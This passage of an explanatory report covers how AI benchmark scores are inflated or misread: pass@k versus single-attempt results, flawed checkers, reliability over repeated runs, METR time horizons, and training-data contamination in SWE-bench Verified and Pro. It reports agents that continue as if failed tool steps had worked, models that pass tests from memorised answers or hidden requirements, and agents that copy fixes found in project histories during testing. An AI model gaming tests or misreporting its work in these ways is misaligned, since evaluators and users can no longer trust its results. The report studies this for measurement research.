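The paper compares its 56% on SWE-bench Lite with 43%, the best result any system had then achieved with one attempt per bug. The two figures support different claims, because the 56% counts a bug as fixed if any of 250 repairs passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer with a new bug wouldn't have. The paper's cost comparison has the same weakness. Five attempts per bug with the cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed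 26.7% for $51. The saving is real only if there is a way to identify a correct repair among the five. Formal proofs do have such a method, because a proof checker works as well on a new theorem as on an old one.

### Picking out the correct answer

Brown and colleagues also measured how much of the gain remains without an answer key. On the two mathematics sets, they tried three ways of choosing an answer from the attempts: a majority vote, the answer ranked highest by a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, the smaller Llama model solved 82.9% of problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% with the selection method that improved most.

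The extra attempts helped so little because they mostly added correct answers to problems that the model solves once in hundreds of tries. A majority vote discards such rare answers, and a reward model has to rank them above thousands of wrong ones. A better checker might have picked them out. When Brown and colleagues read 105 of the solutions behind correct GSM8K answers, they found that over 90% used correct reasoning, including most of those for problems that the model rarely solved. They also found that one problem had a wrong official answer. It was the only GSM8K problem for which the larger Llama model never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

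Automatic tests are also sometimes wrong. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs, the same repair could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, so a system with 250 attempts had many chances to pass by luck. Removing those bugs changed the overall result little, however. In the programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

Stroebl and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied such errors with programming benchmarks that exist in two versions. They used the original, small set of unit tests to choose among a model's programs, then ran the chosen programs through a much larger set. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often.

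Much of the later work has tried to improve the checkers. According to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), a 2025 method that combines several weak checkers closed part of the gap between producing a correct answer and recognising it. Other systems run candidate programs against tests that a model has written. But *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reviews studies in which language model judges rewarded answers for containing certain trigger words, and others in which rule-based checkers rejected correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from an imperfect checker depends on how often it accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects correct ones, and how well the model's samples cover the good answers.

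Asking a model how sure it is doesn't seem to help identify its successful attempts. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reran agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published research. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. This underconfidence wouldn't matter if they were more confident when they succeeded, but no agent's confidence appeared to separate its successes from its failures better than random guessing.

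### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers have also used results at large values of k as evidence in a debate about training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. This sharply raises single-attempt scores, but researchers disagree about whether the model can then solve problems that were previously beyond it or only solves more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally.

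*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME exam, the base model overtook the trained one even where it trailed by nearly 30 points with one attempt.

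Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its score over many attempts. In an invented benchmark with two problems, the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The average single-attempt score rises from 25.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

Because a model given many attempts can guess a correct answer, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained correct reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, where very few problems qualified, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. A further analysis suggested that the trained models' solutions were already among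 those the base models can produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing reasoning easier to sample but adds no new reasoning, whereas distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions) can extend what a model can solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that base models catch up with their trained versions over many attempts because ordinary pass@k checks only the final answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes out) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained from it, for K up to 1,024. By ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When a language model also checked the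 reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks training made little difference, and on Minerva it made none.

This result depends on the accuracy of the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and also reported a strict count of solutions that passed every check. But they treated incomplete reasoning as wrong, so a base model that hasn't learned to set out its steps may lose marks for omitting steps it could have supplied. The solutions that Yue and colleagues marked by hand are evidence against the result, but they cover only six AIME problems, too few to settle the matter.

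Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The training method scores each attempt against the average of its group, so under that condition sound attempts score above average and training reinforces them. They accept that the condition can fail when a model has learned an unsound shortcut that happens to give correct answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is more sceptical.

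Dragoi and colleagues kept the ordinary checker but changed how often a model had to succeed on a problem for it to count as solved. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five methods, then tested them on mathematics problems that differed from the training problems. The starting model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. The best of the trained copies solved 33.6% and 23.3% at those thresholds. On one set of probability problems, the starting model did well when the required success rate was below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the required rate reached 2.5%. On a set of integration problems, however, one of the five methods left the model worse than it started at both thresholds.

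| Measure | What counts as being able to solve a problem | Which model led |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k at large k (Yue and colleagues) | at least one correct answer in k attempts | base model |
| CoT-Pass@K (Wen and colleagues) | at least one correct answer with correct reasoning | trained model on AIME, with little or no difference elsewhere |
| Cover@τ (Dragoi and colleagues) | correct answers in at least a share τ of attempts | usually a trained model, unless τ is very small |

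These findings mostly don't contradict one another, because pass@k supports claims about whether a model can solve a problem at all, while Cover@τ supports claims about how often it does. The only factual disagreement is between Yue and Wen, over how often a base model's rare correct answers rest on sound reasoning.

It is also now doubtful that the crossover is a general feature of reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues point to another team whose trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark as k grew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training tends to stay within the base model's limits because a problem the model never solves during training provides no successful attempt to reinforce. It argues that a curriculum can help the model solve such problems. As a fair test, it proposes checking whether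 the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same large number of attempts.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tried a remedy that takes less compute. They reworded each training problem in three ways so that the model would try more varied approaches and fewer groups of attempts would all fail or all succeed. This raised pass@32 by an average of 4 to 5 points for two small Qwen3 models. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show a crossover, since many of the curves in the 2025 study crossed only at higher numbers of attempts.

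All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. For the leading models, the original question may be almost impossible to test. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra, a model built partly with reinforcement learning, improved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers. It seems very unlikely that the base model could have done this in 1,024 attempts, but a defender of the 2025 conclusion could always ask for a test with more attempts.

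### Succeeding every time

When GPT-4o had to complete each of τ-bench's shop requests in all eight attempts, its score fell from 61% to 25%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) labels the 25% "pass@8", which normally means at least one success in eight attempts, so it helps to check which measure a paper uses.

Newer models do better, but many still lose most of their score when they have to succeed repeatedly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. A simulated customer reveals some facts only if the agent asks. After each attempt, software checks the company's records for missing, wrong or unwanted changes, then restores the records for the next one. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

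Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt score, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model, was only nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but it completed just 17.6% of the tasks on all 20. The open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.7% on single attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% on all 20 attempts, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for nearly four-fifths of the tasks.

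Li and colleagues found that in about four-fifths of the failures, the agent hadn't recovered from an error or a fruitless search in one of its tools, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed some records, so a user couldn't have spotted the failure from the final message. Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself, because the simulated customer doesn't always reply the same way.

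*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran benchmark tasks to see whether the recorded results would hold. A Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time, so a single run could have recorded up to 12 successes that the model couldn't reliably repeat. On 50 tasks that all the models repeated, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for one of OpenAI's GPT models to 46% for Sonnet. Each model's average over all tasks still barely changed, because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancelled out.

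Accuracy and consistency sometimes go together. On CORE-Bench, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. However, its consistency measure gives an agent as much credit for failing a task every time as for passing it every time.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR is an organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own. Its main result, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's predicted success rate falls to 50% or to 80%.

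METR measures task length by timing skilled professionals on most of its more than a hundred tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is in human time, and the model is usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

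GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum post (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the task length by a factor of more than five. If the same curve held at higher levels, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

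A 50% horizon could describe a model that always solves half the tasks of that length, or one that solves each of them half the time. *Beyond pass@1* criticises the measure for not distinguishing the two. In METR's data on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tern, the invented model, has a similar pattern.

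The newest horizons are much longer and much less certain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Setting an upper limit requires tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that few were left. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been real or a statistical artefact. The choice of statistical model also matters more than it used to. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

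By October 2026, the leading time horizon estimates were at least 16 hours for 50% success and 3 to 4 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 80% figure is now probably more informative. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The 80% horizon follows a very similar trend, so Metavert infers that the ratio between them isn't shrinking.

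These long horizons may be somewhat overstated. Metavert reports that METR reviewed the runs its checkers had passed on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those successes illegitimate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

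### How developers report attempts

In February 2025, xAI announced its Grok 3 model with charts that showed it scoring higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on the AIME exam. The Grok 3 scores included a majority vote among 64 samples, while the o3-mini score came from single attempts. OpenAI employees objected that the charts left out o3-mini's 64-sample score, and that o3-mini on its high setting was ahead when both models had one attempt. xAI staff replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. A 64-sample vote is a legitimate result, and a user can obtain it without an answer key, but each answer takes 64 samples instead of one.

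OpenAI was more open about the number of attempts in its announcement of Astra. In SRE-Bench, one of the tests it reported, a model must work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

Readers can see from the two figures that the models fail in different ways. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have brought it to about 96%. It reached only 68.7%, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it fails nearly every time. With more attempts, Astra solved almost all the tasks it had missed at first. The choice of figure also changes how large Astra's improvement over Sol looks. Sol failed about 4 times as many tasks as Astra with one attempt, and about 39 times as many with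 four.

OpenAI used the 88.0% in its table of results, but others didn't always repeat it. In its summary of the launch, *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) gave only the four-attempt scores. It did label them "within four attempts"; without that label, readers would have taken 99.2% for the normal success rate.

The single-attempt scores also involve some selection. According to a note under the table, each score is the maximum at any effort level, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. The best level may differ between benchmarks, so a customer who picks one setting might not get all the published scores. Scores also depend on how long an attempt is allowed to run. OpenAI points out that on a set of recent software vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

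The word "attempt" is also becoming harder to define. Brown and colleagues kept their 10,000 samples separate, but a system can now draft several solutions in parallel, compare them and submit one, or continue a failed solution instead of starting again. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* argues that scores from such different procedures don't measure the same thing, even when they are all labeled pass@k. Most testers would count a system that drafts 64 solutions internally and submits one as making a single attempt, although it does much the same work as Grok 3 did for its 64-sample vote.

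## Tests for answers seen in training

When 20 of Tern's 100 tasks leaked with their answers, its single-attempt score rose from 50 to 60. That example assumed Tern remembered every leaked answer and learned nothing else from them. A real model may remember only part of a task, or may learn from the leaked tasks how to solve others, so the effect on its score can be smaller or larger.

### How test material enters training data

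Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web (pre-training), and then on smaller sets of worked examples and problems (post-training). Test material can enter the training data at either stage. The simplest route is a verbatim copy, as when a web crawler collects a page where someone has posted the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists less direct routes, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and synthetic training data. When benchmark makers take tasks from public software projects, the answers are usually already online in the repaired code, its release notes and the programmers' discussion. Developers can also write new tasks in a benchmark's format, such as that of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and train on those without using the test itself.

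These routes don't raise scores equally. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on copies of half of a benchmark's tasks and then tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning about long stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming exercises). Some copies were exact, and others kept the logic of a task but changed its wording or details.

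| Extra training material | Tested on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | whole benchmark | 66% | 37% | 46% |
| Exact copies | copied half | 88% | 48% | 63% |
| Exact copies | other half | 87% | 43% | 49% |
| Reworded copies | copied half | 86–88% | 28–39% | 55% |
| Reworded copies | other half | 86–88% | 28–37% | 54% |
| Similar texts that aren't copies | whole benchmark | 65–69% | 23% | 49% |

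On MBPP, an exact copy of a task mostly taught the model that task's answer, while a reworded copy taught it a method that also worked on other tasks. On MuSR, both kinds of copy raised scores on both halves by about 20 points, so the model must have learned how these stories work and not just how each one ends. Its score on a different set of detective stories didn't change, but that is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because the score was close to chance throughout. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of that test.

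Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task in substance, and added reworded MuSR stories to ordinary training data at that rate for each story. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on stories they hadn't seen than the same models did after training on clean data. However, the experiment duplicated 125 stories, so the reworded versions made up 5% of the data, which may be more than a single benchmark's usual share.

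The measured effect of leaked test tasks also depends on the stage of training at which scores are compared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), small models were trained on test tasks early in pre-training. Their scores jumped, then fell back to the level of clean models as pre-training continued. After post-training, the advantage reappeared, mostly between 2% and 4%. A developer who compared scores only before post-training could wrongly conclude that the leak had done no harm.

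### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for passages that also appear in the test. Developers usually look for long runs of identical text. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching strings of 50 characters. Olmo 3's developers filtered their data and reported scores on the ZebraLogic test, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test, word for word, in the model's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

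A search for identical text misses reworded tasks. To find those, Spiesberger and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers, retrieved the training passages closest to each test task, and had a language model judge the pairs. A pair counted as a duplicate if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test task. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the tasks in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several developers' published filters to these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

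The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code is likely to contain. If a model learned the exercise there, it is partly a matter of definition whether it has seen the test or simply learned to program. A more practical limit is that few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it.

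### Asking a model to reproduce the test

A tester without the training data can still check what the model remembers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems. The model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Probably only a small part of this result comes from endings that can be predicted from the beginning of the problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models were good at completing older mathematics problems, while a small Llama model could complete almost none.

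Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, removed the hint. They gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. They counted a different test item as leaked if the model went on to write it out and the question, options and reference answer all matched.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that OpenAI published with Codex, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In one HumanEval problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

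Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item as wrong and recalculated the models' scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. The recalculated score is a lower limit, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them in training.

A model can also have learned a test without reciting it. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more test cases, and the same rule counts only 6% of it as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because the reference programs differ. The rule doesn't count paraphrases as leaks either. The method also needs a base model, which most leading developers don't release.

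A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it was exposed to a benchmark's answers in training. Qin and colleagues describe a November 2026 report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents. In 23% of attempts, the model's reasoning included requirements that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests. This never happened with its predecessor. When a changed task contradicted one of these requirements, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original requirement.

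Qin and colleagues repeated part of this study with Kimi K3.1 Pro and found such statements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. A language model did the counting, and some of the requirements may be guessable. In a task about writing four-part harmony, for example, Kimi named the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks also give standard ranges. Guessing is a less likely explanation when a model follows a rule that its instructions contradict.

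### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model's training data should contain nothing from after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on tasks from before that date, it may be remembering them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) applied this idea to forecasting questions, where a model may already know the outcome. It ranked models on 208 questions, and again on a clean set of 94. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. With so few questions, chance alone would have moved some models.

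New tasks may also be harder than old ones. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model with a July 2024 cutoff solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes the gap mainly to harder problems, because the model reached a final answer less often on the 2025 exam, and every answer it did reach was right. But memory could also contribute to the gap, since a model that partly remembers a solution would reach an answer more often. The 2025 score is also based on only 30 problems, of which the model solved 11.

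A model's published cutoff date can mislead. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that it usually describes pre-training, while post-training data can be newer. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, so its post-training data could have included the physics olympiad of July 2025. A comparison is safe only if its tasks appeared after the model's release.

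### Writing fresh versions of old tasks

Testers can change old tasks so that a remembered answer no longer works, instead of waiting for new ones. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for mathematics. For each old problem, a language model writes a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with suitable values, and another program that computes the answer. With the original values, the answer program must give the original answer. Six experts with doctorates independently solved 220 of the resulting problems to check them, and accepted them all.

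Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on the original problems and the new versions. The average score fell from 84.5% to 70.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.2% to 72.1% on AIME 2025. All 16 models scored lower on the new versions of both exams. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on the 2024 exam, and GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

Scores barely changed on two other benchmarks used as controls. GSM8K is well known but easy, and Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. Exposure therefore seems to inflate scores mainly on problems that are both well known and hard, since a leaked answer adds little when the model could have solved the problem anyway. The GSM8K result also suggests that Qin and colleagues' recalculation, which lowered ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, can overstate the effect of exposure, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test ERNIE.

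New values can make a problem harder even for a model that has never seen the original. In one example, the original solution needed only four cases, and a model stopped at four when the new values required more. A student who had never seen the original might make the same mistake. The Beyond-AIME control rules out this explanation only if its problems are just as sensitive to a change of values. The test can also miss exposure, because a model that learned a technique from a leaked solution can apply it to the new version. It works only where a program can compute the answer.

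In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for software. They reworded the reports of the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions throughout each project, and rearranged and rewrote some of the code without changing the programs' behaviour. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with renaming accounting for most of the drop. For the two models whose steps the study analysed, more than 80% of the extra work went into navigating the code.

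The changes might simply have made the tasks harder, so they were also tested on 110 newer tasks that GPT-5.4-mini couldn't have seen. The model scored 17.3% both with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes didn't make the tasks harder, but the model solved only 19 tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on the older benchmark would have been only four or five tasks.

Part of the advantage that disappeared was legitimate. Many of the tasks come from popular projects such as Django, a tool for building websites, and a programmer who knows Django well will also find a bug there faster. This knowledge would help a company that uses Django, but not one whose code is unfamiliar to the model. But the models had also memorized details of specific tasks. Experts revealed each bug report piece by piece and checked whether a model supplied details it hadn't yet been given. Every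 model they tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it gave details of the actual repair or its tests.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Remembering the repair especially helps a model when a benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of an older benchmark. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. By early 2026, most leading developers were reporting their models' scores on the benchmark, but the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

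In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI examined whether flawed tasks explained the models' remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

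| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. Another task comes from a repair that fixed three faults. Its description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

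Some press reports misstated the 59.4% flaw rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only tasks that were difficult for o3. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed only those tasks would score 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best published result.

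Near that limit, a model can improve mainly by passing tests that a competent programmer would fail, most reliably by having memorized the original fix. OpenAI noticed this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. However, OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them, and a model might infer some of the missing details from the surrounding code.

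To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task and the reference repair, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One language model judged how much each answer revealed, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself, and people reviewed the most striking cases.

All three models reproduced some of the test material. GPT-5.2 gave the exact repair for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another repair had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and repair, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. These examples show that models from three developers had seen some of the test. They don't show which model gained most, because OpenAI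 didn't publish how many tasks each one remembered. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The retraction of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro contains longer tasks. OpenAI's initial checks found fewer and milder signs of memorization in it, and no model reproduced a complete repair. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

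OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

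Many of the flaws were the same as before, with tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. Some descriptions were misleading. For example, one specified a single space at the start of a line where the tests required two. Other tests were so lenient that incomplete repairs passed.

These figures imply that leading models passed many broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%, but the best score was 80.3%. Lenient tests could explain part of the difference, since they were the main flaw in 4% to 9% of all tasks. The remaining successes must have come from good guesses, memory, or tasks the auditors wrongly judged broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests require names that a model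 could only guess or remember. Models had also found answers in the projects' histories during testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

A developer can gain from retiring a benchmark on which its rivals lead. The Decoder raised this possibility in February, noting that contamination can inflate the scores of competitors, particularly open-source ones. But OpenAI's evidence also included its own model, and Chen, Yang and colleagues independently found signs of memorization in most of the tasks. The models' exposure to the tasks is therefore real, regardless of OpenAI's motives.

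The motive matters more in the choice of a replacement. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark, so others can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra also notes that developers increasingly quote internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score and also reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, with no results for other developers' models. An internal test may well be less affected by memorisation, but outsiders can't check this.

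### Evidence that exposure matters less

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) found no consistent advantage on older tasks. It had agents try to rediscover the findings of published research, and compared their scores on studies from before and after the models' cutoffs at the same level of difficulty. With GPT-5, the agent scored 61.8 on easy older tasks and 61.6 on easy newer ones. It scored higher on older tasks than on newer ones at medium difficulty, but lower on older tasks at the hard level. The benchmark had only 40 tasks, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

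In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, several models did better on questions from newer sources. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.5% of these correctly, compared with 59.6% of the older ones. Not having seen a question in training can't by itself make it easier, so the newer questions probably differ in some other way, and that difference could hide an advantage from having seen the older ones. The latest models also had very few newer questions, and GPT-5.4 had only three.

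A larger study raises doubts about how much keeping a test secret helps. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Its saturation index compares the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores with the margin of error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to that margin and near 0 when it is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, but private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones of similar age.

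The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the margin of error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark with 500 questions is treated as having about 22. If its highest and fifth-highest scores are 80% and 75%, its saturation index is 0.85, which they class as high. With the usual margin of error for 500 questions, the index would be 0.03. They found that this choice changed the category of most benchmarks but had little effect on their order, so the comparison between public and private benchmarks is probably more robust than the number of saturated benchmarks.

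That comparison includes only four private benchmarks, too few to reveal even a fairly large difference. More importantly, the index doesn't measure whether models have seen the answers. The best models can get similar scores on a private test because they have all mastered the skill, and on a public test because they have all seen the answers. If only one of them had seen the answers, its lead would make the benchmark look less saturated. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that secrecy alone keeps a benchmark useful for ranking the best models, but it doesn't show that scores on public benchmarks are free of memorised answers.

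## Answers found during the test

A model that never saw a benchmark in training can still find the answers during the test if it has access to them. The original fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench and its successors are public, so an agent that can search the web or read a project's later commits may find a fix and copy it instead of working one out.

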